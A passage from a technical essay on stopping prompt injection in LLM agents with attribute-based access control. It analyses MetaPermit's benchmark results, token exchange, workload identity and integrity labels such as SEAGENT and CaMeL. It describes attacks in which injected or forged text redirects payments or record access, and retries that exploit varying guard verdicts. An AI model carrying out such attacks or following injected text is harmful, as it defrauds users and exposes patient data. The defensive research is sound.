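in the order of the attribute table. Alice does want an action, her request is clear, sending money is risky, and the payment tool directly serves a refund. But she never mentioned Eve, so the arguments are misaligned. Rules 1 to 3 don't match, and rule 4 denies the call. The enforcement point sends the reason back to the agent, which then proposes the transfer to Bob. This time the arguments are aligned, and rule 8 permits the payment.

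Explaining a denial seems to help the agent recover. In 70 cases that involved denials, agents completed 60.0% of the users' tasks when they received a reason and 52.9% when they received only a refusal.

### Results on AgentDojo and AgentDyn

Ma and colleagues tested every pair of user task and attacker goal in the two test sets with five standard attack wordings, for a total of 7,545 attacks. They used two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and MiniMax-M2.7, and in each run the same model served as the agent and as part of the defence. For comparison, they tested CaMeL, which keeps outside text away from the model that chooses tool calls, and IPIGuard, which restricts the agent to a plan made before it reads outside text. Utility is the share of user tasks completed during an attack. The last two columns are averages across the individual settings, weighted by number of cases.

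| Model and defence | Attack success | Utility overall | Utility on AgentDojo | Utility on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, none | 26.49% | 62.37% | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, CaMeL | 0.46% | 42.21% | 67.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, IPIGuard | 3.14% | 41.96% | 62.4% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit | 0% | 50.13% | 71.2% | 14.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, none | 2.85% | 62.77% | 72.0% | 47.2% |
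| MiniMax-M2.7, CaMeL | 0.27% | 25.83% | 41.1% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, IPIGuard | 0.91% | 30.27% | 47.8% | 0.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, MetaPermit | 0.08% | 53.92% | 69.4% | 27.6% |

The 0.08% represents six cases. In all six, the attacker's text appeared only in the model's private reasoning, where the model rejected it. On AgentDojo, MetaPermit even raised Qwen's utility, presumably because the attacks had been diverting the undefended agent from its tasks.

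On AgentDyn, however, Qwen's utility fell by three quarters, and in the shopping tasks it fell from 45.1% to 9.3%. This is probably because the alignment attributes compare a call with what the user said, while AgentDyn's tasks leave much unsaid and depend on instructions from third parties. The inference prompt tells the model to class a value as misaligned if it appears only in outside content and the request doesn't need it. That instruction stops Eve, but it also requires the model to judge correctly what a vaguely worded request needs, and a cautious model will often judge against the agent.

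MetaPermit still did better on AgentDyn than CaMeL and IPIGuard, partly because those two worked poorly with the models tested. CaMeL requires the model to write a complete program, and MiniMax-M2.7 usually wrote one that stopped after fetching the data. With IPIGuard, it often described its planned tool calls in ordinary text, which the system could not execute. Ma and colleagues therefore present the figures as out-of-the-box performance, and a team that adapted either defence to its model might close some of the gap.

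The zero in the Qwen3-235B row depends on the model as well as the policy, because the rules need accurate attribute values to work. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B and the same nine rules, the benchmark's checkers counted successful attacks in 1.50% of cases, down from 9.01% without a defence.

Another test compared MetaPermit with a guard that uses the same model but returns the verdict directly. On a sample of cases with Qwen3-235B, attack success was 0% for MetaPermit and 0.25% for the direct guard, and utility was 29.25% and 12.75%, respectively. With MiniMax-M2.7, attack success was 0.20% and 0.61%, and utility was 45.66% and 41.96%. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the output. But the prompts they print also differ in content. MetaPermit's includes a long passage on which parts of the context to distrust, which the direct guard's lacks. A fairer test would include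 this passage in both prompts.

### Attributes that outside text was not supposed to reach

Ma and colleagues say that retrieved content can't affect intent_is_action or intent_clarity because both depend only on the user's own words, but their implementation doesn't enforce this. A single call to the inference model produces all five values, and its input includes every earlier tool result. The prompt includes an instruction to treat those results as untrusted, but models don't always follow such instructions, which is why prompt injection is possible.

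The researchers gave the attacker's tool call directly to the inference model, so they could test it even where the agent would have ignored the attack. The context also contained injected text that revealed the attributes and the rules and asked for values that would lead to a permit. A control run used the same call without that text. Across the resulting 95 malicious calls, the researchers counted how often each attribute changed from a blocking value in the control run to a permitting one when the injected text was present.

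| Attribute | Calls in which it changed to a permitting value, out of 95 | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| intent_risk | 16 | 16.8% |
| intent_is_action | 2 | 2.1% |
| intent_clarity | 1 | 1.1% |
| intent_tool_alignment | 0 | 0% |
| intent_input_alignment | 0 | 0% |

The policy denied all 95 calls, but of the two attributes that outside text should not have been able to affect, one changed in two calls and the other in one. Three changes are too few to tell whether the injected text caused them or they happened by chance, since the control was a separate run of a model whose answers vary. If they happened by chance, the probe hasn't shown that outside text affects these attributes, but the design still doesn't prevent it.

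A simple fix would be to fill in these two attributes with a separate call that contains only the user's request, since MetaPermit's architecture allows for separate classifiers. Outside text could then reach them only if the user pasted it into the request. This would add little protection, because an attacker rarely needs to change either value. Alice did want an action, and her request was clear. The alignment attributes provide most of the protection against an attack, but they are harder to isolate because the model has to look at arguments that the agent chose after reading Eve's note.

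### How many values an attacker has to change

Ma and colleagues argue that MetaPermit is harder to fool than a direct guard, because an attacker must obtain a whole combination of permitting values rather than one wrong verdict. In their refund example, however, one wrong value would have been enough. Alice's genuine request had already supplied the other values, so rule 8 would have permitted Eve's transfer if the inference model had returned "aligned" for it.

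In the probe, input alignment blocked all 95 attack calls and tool alignment blocked 94 of them, so in 94 cases an attacker would have had to change at least two values. How much protection this gives depends on whether errors in the two values are independent. Suppose injected text causes the model to get each value wrong in 10% of cases. If the errors are independent, both values will be wrong in 1% of cases. If a single misunderstanding produces both errors, for example because the model mistakes the attacker's note for the user's own words, the figure could be as high as 10%.

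Psychologists call a related problem in human raters the halo effect, where an overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for it in 12 models that graded essays. Even after adjustment for essay quality, a model's scores on different traits tended to move together, with an average correlation of 0.264. Such figures depend heavily on the calibration method, according to the study, and grading essays is very different from judging tool calls. But MetaPermit's inference model also gives all its answers at once. To avoid halo effects, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its models judge one criterion at a time in its main runs.

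Separate calls would probably help, and separate models might help more, but neither guarantees independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that accurate models do so more than weak ones. Extra checks can also block legitimate requests. When Jing and colleagues added Safeguard as a second check after Qwen3.5-27B and required both to approve, the pair removed the single wrong approval but also refused 171 lawful requests that Qwen3.5-27B had allowed.

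In the probe, errors in risk didn't spread to the alignment attributes, which supports MetaPermit. But the evidence is limited, because even with no failures in 95 trials, the true failure rate for attacks of this kind could be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level.

### The same call, a different answer

The inference model's answers also vary without an attack. Ma and colleagues ran each of 50 authorization queries 20 times on MiniMax-M2.7 with identical input. All five values stayed the same in every run for only 6% of the queries. The final verdict stayed the same for 42%, a higher share because many different combinations of values lead to the same decision. A direct guard gave the same verdict every time for 32%.

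The paper's headline claim of 31% more consistent decisions comes from dividing 42 by 32, which correspond to 21 and 16 queries in this sample. The fixed policy reduces some of the variation, but more than half of the queries were still permitted in some runs and denied in others.

Such variation is normal for models used as judges. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one rating in five differed from the rating the same model gave most often. Ma and colleagues left the inference model's sampling settings at the providers' defaults. Less random settings would probably make the verdicts steadier, but they wouldn't make the verdicts more accurate, since a model can repeat the same mistake 20 times.

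Variation in the inference model's answers matters most when an agent can retry a denied call. Suppose the answers lead to a denial in 90% of runs for some malicious call. If the runs are independent, an agent that proposes the call five times has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of getting at least one permit. MetaPermit reuses its earlier values when a query is exactly the same, but each denial goes back to the agent as a tool result. This changes the history, so the next attempt normally counts as a new query. The clinic could store the denial and apply it to every later attempt at the same call in that session. Claude Code instead stops and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

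Under the cautious reading of decision integrity, a permit counts if any run could produce it once outside text is present. MetaPermit can't meet that standard, and its designers don't claim it does. They call its guarantee architectural rather than semantic, meaning that the same values always lead to the same verdict but nothing checks that the values are correct.

### Attackers who adapt

The case for MetaPermit therefore rests on tests with fixed attacks, whereas a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. The five wordings came with AgentDojo, and the probe used a single approach.

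Defences have often looked much weaker against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two methods that mark or repeat the trusted text in a prompt, and its adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That filter had an easier job than MetaPermit, though, because it could search each answer for a known secret, whereas code can't look up whether Alice intended a payment.

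*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that an adaptive attacker had only limited success against a sanitizer, a component that cleans tool results before the agent reads them. More recent models also resist many attacks, but they resist fewer as the attacker's budget grows. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% when the attacker had the largest budget tested. None of these studies tested MetaPermit, so they don't provide a failure rate for it, but they suggest that its failure rates of zero would rise against a persistent attacker.

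The standard attacks also leave out forged data. All five wordings are instructions to the agent, and Eve's note fails because Alice never mentioned Eve. Suppose instead that Alice gives only Bob's name, and the agent has to find his account number in the transaction list. Eve could write a note that imitates a record of a payment from Bob but contains her own account number. The proposed transfer would then appear to go to Bob, and the inference model, which reads the same list, might well classify it as aligned. Choi and colleagues found that defences which stopped nearly all injected instructions still let many forged records through.

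A model's mistakes do less damage when its judgement can only narrow a permission that other checks have already granted. *ActGov* (2026) works roughly this way. It first limits the agent to the tools a task requires. Within that limit, a model extracts features, such as where an argument came from, and fixed rules decide. If the clinic added an inferred purpose to its conditions on role, shift and ownership, even an attacker who completely fooled the model couldn't open a record that those conditions protect. The records of Northside's own patients would still be exposed while the nurse is on shift, unless the clinic also kept its condition on outside messages.

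## Verifying attributes at their source

A guess about the nurse's purpose does little harm if it can only narrow the access that her role, her shift and the record's ownership already allow. But those three values must then be correct. To verify a value, the decision point needs evidence of who issued it, which person or record it describes, how the issuer determined it, and whether it is still true.

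A value can pass most of these tests and still be useless. The personnel office may have signed a correct and current statement that Maria Reyes is a nurse, but somebody else may be making the request. The ward manager is the right person to decide who is on shift, but what she entered on Monday may be wrong by Wednesday.

### What NIST asks of an attribute

NIST's 2014 guide to ABAC called for good attribute data but didn't explain in detail how to judge it. *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (Special Publication 800-205; Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019) supplied that detail in five areas. Preparation covers which attributes an organisation defines and who governs them. Veracity covers whether the values are correct and their sources trustworthy. Security covers protecting values in storage and on the network, readiness covers how current and available they are, and management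 includes logs and reviews. A wrong value has the same effect on access whether it results from complacency, error, delay or malice.

Hu and colleagues give a sample scale of trustworthiness that rates self-reported values and values from public third-party sources as low, values from an authenticated source as medium, and values from the original source as high. They also distinguish whether a value is true from which authority issued it. For example, a lender may think a credit score is wrong and still be certain which agency issued it. A signature can help confirm only the issuer.

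Grassi, Lefkovitz and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute Metadata* (NIST Internal Report 8112), propose 15 optional facts that can accompany an attribute value. One is its pedigree, which describes where the value came from. An authoritative value came straight from the body responsible for it, such as a driver's licence number from the licensing office. A sourced value came from somewhere else, such as a data broker, and a self-asserted value came from the person it describes. A derived value was worked out from other data, as when a ride-sharing app guesses a home address from pick-up points.

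The schema covers individuals, not software, but the clinic could still use it to compare the nurse's role with a purpose that a language model inferred.

| Metadata | Nurse's role | Inferred purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Personnel office | Inference model |
| Pedigree | Authoritative | Derived |
| Verifier | Origin | Not verified |
| Verification method | Check against a record | Not verified |
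| Last verification | 1 October | None |
| Expiration date | End of contract | None |

A policy that accepts only verified values would reject this purpose, however good the model was. If the agent writes the purpose itself, the value is not even self-asserted, because the nurse never supplied it. Some self-asserted values can be verified. For example, a company can send a code to a phone number, and a correct reply shows that the person has the phone. It is hard to think of a comparable test for why somebody wants a record.

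Grassi and colleagues also distinguish when an attribute was last verified from when it was last refreshed. For example, a program can copy the duty roster every ten minutes without anyone checking that the people on it came to work.

The clinic could turn all this into a test that each value must pass before the rule uses it:

accept = (issuer ∈ I) ∧ (person or record described = person or record in the request) ∧ (method ∈ M) ∧ (now − last verified ≤ D)

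Here I is the set of issuers the clinic trusts for that attribute, M is the set of verification methods it accepts, and D is the maximum age it allows. Choosing I means deciding and recording who "controls" the attribute, in the sense of Abadi and colleagues' logic. D might be a year for a nurse's role and a few minutes for her shift status.

If a value fails the test, the decision point should deny the request. Discarding the value instead could undo a prohibition that depends on it, such as a ban on anyone with a second employer.

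### Scores that hide the weak value

Both NIST documents suggest that organisations could turn metadata into confidence scores. Hu and colleagues raise but do not resolve the case of a decision that uses one low-quality attribute and one high-quality attribute. Averaging the scores would be a mistake. If the clinic scores role, shift status and ownership at 3 and purpose at 1, the average is 2.5. But a message that has steered the nurse's agent needs to change only the purpose, so the rule is as weak against this attack as the attribute that scored 1. Setting a minimum score for each attribute would avoid this problem.

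Provenance can also reveal private information. Grassi and colleagues point out that naming an employer as the verifier of someone's home address reveals where that person works. Issuers can limit what they disclose by answering a narrower question, so the roster can return "on shift: yes" instead of the nurse's working week.

### Which program is calling

At 9:10 a.m., Reyes asks the agent to open record 311 for the dressing change. The records service first has to establish which program is calling it. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists several standards that could help. One is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a framework for giving running software cryptographic identities. The SPIRE software implements it.

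SPIRE runs a component on each machine. When the clinic's agent requests an identity, this component queries the operating system or hosting platform, rather than the agent, for details about the calling process, such as the account it runs under and the software image it started from. If these details match entries that an administrator registered earlier, SPIRE issues a short-lived credential that identifies the caller as the clinic's records agent. This kind of check on running software is called attestation.

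Registering agents takes some discipline. Pankit Desai, co-founder of the security company Sequretek, observes in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that a developer can create, change or delete an agent inside an application without involving the central identity system. SPIRE does not issue a credential to an unregistered agent, but the developer may give it a password or key that belongs to something else.

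The WIMSE group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, works on identity for software that runs across several systems. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software that runs for a specific purpose and may have several running instances. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey et al., 2026) defines the credentials that workloads present. The clinic's morning and afternoon sessions could therefore belong to one workload and present the same identity, even though only the afternoon session has read an outside message.

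### Who the agent acts for

The records service has now identified the caller as the clinic's agent, but the rule depends on the nurse. The clinic can link the agent's request to the nurse with OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020. A token is a signed statement that a service can check for itself. The agent sends the clinic's token service its own credential and a token showing that Reyes has logged in. The token service checks both and returns a new token.

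| Field | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maria Reyes | Her login |
| Actor | Records agent | Its workload credential |
| Audience | Records service | The agent's request, checked against policy |
| Scope | Read records | The agent's request, checked against policy |
| Expiry | 9:15 a.m. | The token service's clock |

RFC 8693 calls this delegation. It also describes impersonation, in which the new token names only Reyes, so the records service can't distinguish the agent from her. Giving the agent her password has much the same effect. In the NIST blog post *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) warns against sharing credentials this way because it obscures who acted. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, Fisher sees this as a legal and privacy problem as well as a security one when medical records or financial transactions are involved. He also recommends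 short-lived credentials for short-lived agents and mentions DPoP, which ties a token to a secret key so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

The token in the table contains identities and limits but omits role and shift status, which could change before the token expires. Suppose the clinic copies the roster every 10 minutes and writes "on shift" into tokens that last 15 minutes. A token issued just before the next copy could rely on information nearly 10 minutes old, so Reyes's agent could keep its access for nearly 25 minutes after she goes off duty. If the decision point instead checks the copied roster at every request, the agent would lose access within 10 minutes.

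Hu and colleagues describe two ways to store attribute values. In many systems based on XACML, the decision point fetches attributes from remote sources, so the clinic has to protect the sources and the connections as well as the decision point. Next Generation Access Control, another ABAC standard, can hold policies and attributes together in the decision point's memory. Booth and colleagues add that the standard supports policy updates triggered by events, so the system could remove a permission as soon as somebody records the end of a shift.

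### When a second agent joins in

Suppose Reyes also wants last week's photograph of the wound. The records agent can't open images, so it passes the task to an imaging agent elsewhere in the clinic's system. The image store must then decide whether to allow a request from a program Reyes has never used.

The clinic could use transaction tokens, a format the IETF's OAuth group has been developing. When Reyes's request enters the system, a token service issues a short-lived signed token that records who started the transaction and details such as the patient number. Each program passes the token to the next. If a program changes "311" to "512", the signature no longer matches and the image store rejects the token. The format is for programs within one trust domain, so an agent at another company would need a separate arrangement.

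If the token service does not expand a token's scope after issuing it, the imaging agent can add only some things to the request.

| Part of the request | What the imaging agent can do |
|---|---|
| Reyes's identity | Pass it on, but not replace it |
| Its own identity | Add it, using its own credential as proof |
| Scope | Ask for less, but not for more |
| Patient number in the token | Pass it on unchanged |
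| Arguments of its own tool calls | Choose them freely, subject to the rules |
| Text of its reply | Write anything |

The last two rows matter most for prompt injection. The image store can compare the imaging agent's arguments with the token and refuse to open patient 512's photographs, but only if the rule includes that comparison. The imaging agent's reply is harder to deal with because it enters the records agent's context window as text that the transaction token's signature doesn't cover. If the imaging agent has read a hostile caption, its reply can carry the caption's wording to the records agent, which never opened the image.

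The token service may also have signed the wrong patient number. If Reyes selected record 311 on a screen that the agent can't operate, the number reflects her choice. If the records agent's model supplied the number, the token proves only that nobody has altered it since the service signed it.

Under RFC 8693, a token can record a chain by naming the imaging agent as the current actor and, nested inside that entry, the records agent as the previous one. Services must base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only.

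Considering only the current actor is a sensible way to keep decisions simple, but Arden and colleagues' robust authorization requires everyone who contributed to a proof to be trustworthy enough. The image store would treat only the imaging agent as the current actor, even if a hostile message had led the records agent to start the task. A clinic that wants to block such a task should apply its rule at the token service, which can refuse the records agent's request to hand over the task because the records agent is still the current actor at that point.

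### The query to the decision point

Once the enforcement point at the records service has a valid token from the records agent, it requests a decision from the decision point. AuthZEN, an interface developed at the OpenID Foundation, provides a standard format for this request. The query specifies the subject, action, resource and context, which here would be Reyes, "read", record 311 and circumstances such as the time. The decision point replies with true or false. Because the interface is standard, a clinic can buy its records system and its decision point from different companies without writing a special connection between them.

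AuthZEN standardises the format of the query, but system builders decide where its values come from. An enforcement point could copy "purpose = treatment" from the agent's tool call into the context, next to the time from the clinic's clock, and the query would still be valid. It is safer for the enforcement point to send the identities from the token and the record number, and for the decision point to look up the rest. The record number can come from the agent, because that number determines which record the service will open.

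Token exchange has been a published standard for six years, while WIMSE had seven active drafts in mid-2026, according to the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*. The June draft on credentials expires on 20 December 2026, and the July draft of the architecture expires on 7 January 2027. IETF groups routinely replace drafts before they expire, so a clinic that builds on these drafts now should expect some details to change.

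### The five attributes after verification

With these mechanisms in place, the clinic can assign an issuer and a check to each attribute in its rule.

| Attribute | Issuer | Check | Freshness | Remaining route of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Personnel office | Look up the nurse named in the token | Copy refreshed hourly | Someone deceives the personnel office |
| Shift status | Ward manager | Look up the roster, which the agent can't edit | Copy refreshed every 10 minutes | A message prompts a swap that the manager approves too quickly |
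| Record's clinic | Records system | Look up the record by its number | At each request | A scanning tool misfiles a referral letter because of its wording |
| Purpose | No direct issuer; the appointment system is a substitute | Match the patient to today's appointments | At each request | A stranger books an appointment in a patient's name |
| Outside messages read | Program that runs the tool calls | Read the count from that program | At each call | Text arrives through another agent's reply or a stored memory |

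Purpose is harder to verify because no office records a nurse's reason for opening a file. The clinic instead checks whether the patient has an appointment, which is recorded. This substitute will sometimes be wrong. A patient who phones about a test result may have no appointment, and Reyes would have to open that record herself.

The appointment check could still greatly reduce the number of records exposed. Suppose Northside has 6,000 patients and 40 have appointments today. If the agent writes the purpose, a message that steers the agent can get it to open any of the 6,000 records. With the appointment check, the agent can open only 40. The clinic could reduce this further by requiring the appointment to be with Reyes rather than with anyone at Northside.

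The appointment system needs the same scrutiny as the roster. If the agent has a tool for booking appointments, a hostile message could make it book one for patient 512 and then open that patient's record. Every lookup would return accurate data, because the appointment would exist. To prevent this, the clinic could count only appointments that a receptionist has confirmed, or those made before the session began.

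For object attributes, Hu and colleagues suggest cryptographically binding the value to the object. The records system could sign the statement "record 311 belongs to Northside", so that changing the clinic name or record number would make the signature check fail. This protects against tampering after the system makes the entry, but not against an entry that was wrong from the start.

### What a signature leaves open

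After lunch, Reyes's agent opens a message from a stranger that leads it to request record 512, which belongs to a Northside patient with an appointment that day. SPIRE attests the agent as before, because the software image and the account haven't changed. Reyes is still logged in and on shift. The token service issues a genuine token, the transaction token arrives intact, and the AuthZEN query is valid. Without the condition on outside messages, the policy would permit the request.

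These checks all worked as designed. Each one establishes which software is running, whom it acts for or what an office has recorded, and the stranger changed none of those facts. Desai describes the same situation from the application's side, where a manipulated agent appears as a valid identity making an authorized request. DPoP doesn't help either, because it stops someone from using a stolen token, and this agent is using its own token and key.

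Stronger attestation has the same limit. Some computers contain a chip that can sign a measurement of the software they loaded, so a remote service can detect a modified program. If the clinic included the model's weights and system prompt in that measurement, the service could verify that the agent started in its approved condition. But prompt injection happens afterwards, through input that the approved program accepts during normal work.

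Trusted hardware could also sign everything the model read. This would establish exactly what was in the context window, and an investigator could rerun the model with the same settings to confirm that this context produces the request for record 512. But the context includes the stranger's message, so the rerun would confirm that the model produced the manipulated request without showing whether Reyes wanted it. A signed record of input is useful mainly if the policy treats some of that input as a reason for caution.

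If an agent signs "purpose = treatment", the signature proves that the agent made that claim and prevents the agent's operator from denying it later. It doesn't prove that the claim is true, so the decision point still needs a separate reason to trust the agent as an authority on the purpose.

Verification is still worthwhile because it stops many other attacks. A stranger can't pose as Reyes or present an unregistered program as the clinic's agent, and a nurse who left last month can't use her old role. Even a steered agent is limited to one nurse's permissions for a few minutes at a time, and the log records which agent made the request and for whom. If something goes wrong, the clinic can revoke that agent's credential without locking Reyes out of the records.

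### NIST's project on agent identity

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues opened a NIST project on these problems in February 2026 and invited comments until 2 April, mostly by posing questions. One question is whether a system can update authorization policies when an agent's context changes. For example, an agent might gain access to new tools, which raises the questions of how sensitive the data it combines is and whether the user may see the combined answer. A receptionist might be allowed to see both a clinic's appointment list and its pharmacy orders, but together they could reveal who is being treated for HIV.

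The concept paper also raises questions about how to give an agent least privilege when its actions can't be fully predicted, how to limit the damage after a successful prompt injection, and how agents can log their "actions and intent" in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. Good engineering can provide such a log for actions, but a tamper-proof log of intent would preserve whatever the agent wrote, including a purpose that came from a stranger's message.

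Its most relevant proposal for influenced attributes is to track the provenance of user prompts and input data and use it in policy decisions. A decision point could then consider that the agent had read a stranger's message before it asked for record 512, which no credential in the chain shows.

NIST's project excludes systems that consist only of a language model and its training data. It also excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and adds them to a model's prompt. But it covers agents that acquire further context from other resources as they work, and these face the same risk from hostile documents. The initial effort focuses on companies, which have more control over their own agents, and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. That is a reasonable place to start, but it postpones the case in which there is no shared personnel office or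 token service.

Fisher's blog post followed on 27 August. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes his warning that shared credentials, static tokens, overly broad access and too many human approvals would bring back vulnerabilities that identity specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate.

On 27 October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), written by Booth, two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. Its ten tenets draw on more than 600 responses to the concept paper and cover consumer as well as company uses. NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* attributes the change to a September 2026 executive order requiring federal agencies to use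 the term. The project's title has changed too, so anyone looking for its documents should search for both abbreviations.

In Biometric Update's summary, the tenets require every agent to have an identity that is distinct from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should get involved when the stakes are higher. The agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that it can't alter. NIST recommends combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions to stop a confused deputy.

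NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations to produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. Deterministic decisions will need particular care, because a deterministic policy engine can still receive nondeterministic inputs, such as the values that MetaPermit's model infers.

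## Labels that record what an agent has read

When Reyes's agent requested record 512, all its credentials were genuine. Only the count of outside messages showed that a stranger's text had reached the model before the request. An integrity label generalizes that count. Outside text is meant to change the label but can only lower it, and ordinary code outside the model makes the change.

### The low-water-mark rule

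The idea comes from Kenneth Biba's work on integrity in 1977, which gives every subject and every object a level. In the strict version of his model, a subject may not read anything below its own level. An agent under that rule could never open an email from a stranger. Biba's low-water-mark rule allows the read and lowers the reader instead. If i(s) is the subject's level and i(o) is the object's, then

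i(s) after the read = min(i(s), i(o))

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the rule to language models. An agent that reads untrusted data drops in effective integrity and can no longer authorize actions that require high integrity. A companion rule forbids a subject from writing to anything above its integrity level. Without it, an agent that had read a hostile email could put a note in the duty roster, and a later session would trust the note.

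In 2004, Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's model of usage control included mutable attributes in access control. A mutable attribute changes when somebody uses something, as a prepaid balance falls with each purchase, whereas an immutable attribute, such as a job title, is changed by an administrator. An agent's integrity label is a mutable attribute that falls when the agent reads.

### The clinic session, read by read

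Suppose Northside uses three levels. Its own systems are at level 2, patients' messages through the clinic's portal are at 1, and everything else from outside is at 0. Opening a record requires level 2, and proposing an appointment for a receptionist to confirm requires level 1. The program that executes tool calls keeps the label, so the agent can't omit it.

| What the agent reads | Level of the item | Session label afterwards | Open a record | Propose an appointment |
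|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes's request | 2 | 2 | permit | permit |
| Duty roster | 2 | 2 | permit | permit |
| A patient's message | 1 | 1 | deny | permit |
| A supplier's email | 0 | 0 | deny | deny |
| Duty roster again | 2 | 0 | deny | deny |

After reading the patient's message, the agent can still do something useful with it. Rereading the roster at the end doesn't help, because the supplier's email is still in the context window.

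After n reads, the label is L = min(L₀, ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ), where L₀ is the starting level and ℓᵢ is the level of the i-th item read. The clinic's rule becomes B ∧ (L ≥ k), where B covers the nurse's role and the other trusted facts, and k is the level that the action requires. Outside text can only lower L, so it can only remove permissions, as with the count of outside messages. The system therefore has decision integrity if two conditions hold.

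The first is that the agent can't reset the label. Suppose the clinic starts sessions on its waiting-room tablet at level 1, which keeps records closed. A message that led the agent to reset the label to 2 would turn a deny into a permit. In Reyes's session, which began at 2, a reset wouldn't violate the formula for decision integrity, but it would let an agent under a message's control open records again.

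The second condition is that the labels are correct. If the records system files a stranger's letter at level 2, the session label stays at 2 after the agent reads it. B may then use values from the letter. A rule that accepts a patient's consent from any level-2 document would change from deny to permit if the stranger wrote that the patient had consented.

*APPA* (2026) meets the first condition by keeping the label in code that the model can't influence. Updates can only lower the label, whatever tool calls the model proposes. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies the low-water-mark rule to stored memories as well. An entry the agent derives from several sources gets the lowest authority among them, and only the owner can raise it. At Northside, this would stop a supplier's text from entering a new session through memory while the count of outside messages was zero.

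### SEAGENT labels components

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, from January 2026, presents SEAGENT, which applies ABAC to the paths information takes between components. It labels the components rather than individual messages. Each tool has five attributes. Three describe what the tool acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute) and how sensitive the operation is (low, moderate or high). The other two describe whether its output is trusted or unfiltered, and whether it is general or personal. Agents have an integrity label, and document stores have labels for both integrity and privacy. SEAGENT's designers recommend that developers or service providers assign the labels.

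While the agent works, SEAGENT draws a graph with an arrow for each transfer of information. It searches this graph for paths that match its rules before a tool runs. The designers tested four rules.

| Where the information starts | Where it leads | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| External tool with unfiltered output | Tool of moderate or high sensitivity that writes or executes | deny |
| Highly sensitive tool with personal output | Tool for sending email | deny |
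| Unfiltered document store | Any tool of moderate or high sensitivity | deny |
| Unfiltered agent | Any tool of moderate or high sensitivity | deny |

A path can pass through other agents. If an unverified browser agent asks a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door, the fourth rule matches even though the trusted agent makes the call.

SEAGENT permits a call when no rule matches, whereas the Northside clinic's policy denies it. A wrong label that prevents a match therefore causes some inconvenience at Northside but gives an attacker access under SEAGENT. A rule can also refer the decision to the user, who may choose to allow the same path permanently. That is risky because the next message on that path may be hostile.

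SEAGENT resets after each user request by clearing the agent's context along with the graph. If it cleared only the graph, hostile text would remain in the context with no record of its origin. When a later request needs earlier material, a separate model selects stored entries by number, and SEAGENT restores each one with its link to the source. The model can't reword or merge entries, so the record of their origin is kept. A hostile entry might still affect which other entries the model selects, and the graph wouldn't record that influence.

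On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against the undefended agent in 39.14% of cases and against SEAGENT in none. SEAGENT also stopped every attack on InjecAgent, an older test set, including attacks through document stores that had succeeded up to 80% of the time. The designers measured usefulness on different tasks, including the 214 in API-Bank. In single-tool tasks, SEAGENT got 74.73% of tool calls right, compared with 70.33% for the undefended agent. In two-tool tasks, it got 71.34% right, compared with 79.27% for the undefended agent. With SEAGENT's memory component switched on, the two-tool figure was 50.00%, compared with 74.39% for the undefended agent in that version of the test. Another test, with several agents, used simulated tools without labels, so it doesn't measure how much the labels reduce usefulness.

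### CaMeL labels values

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tracks each value separately. A model that never reads outside text turns the user's request into a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and records each value's sources and permitted readers. A value computed from two others inherits the restrictions of both. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their records against that tool's policy.

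Suppose Reyes asks the agent to send Dr Osei the phone number in a patient's message. The recipient comes from her request and the staff directory, while the number comes from the message. A policy can require a trusted recipient and accept an untrusted number. A single label for the session might block the tool call because the agent has read the message.

The interpreter tracks where data comes from, but people have to write the policies that determine which sources each tool should accept. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn on the grounds that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each setting.

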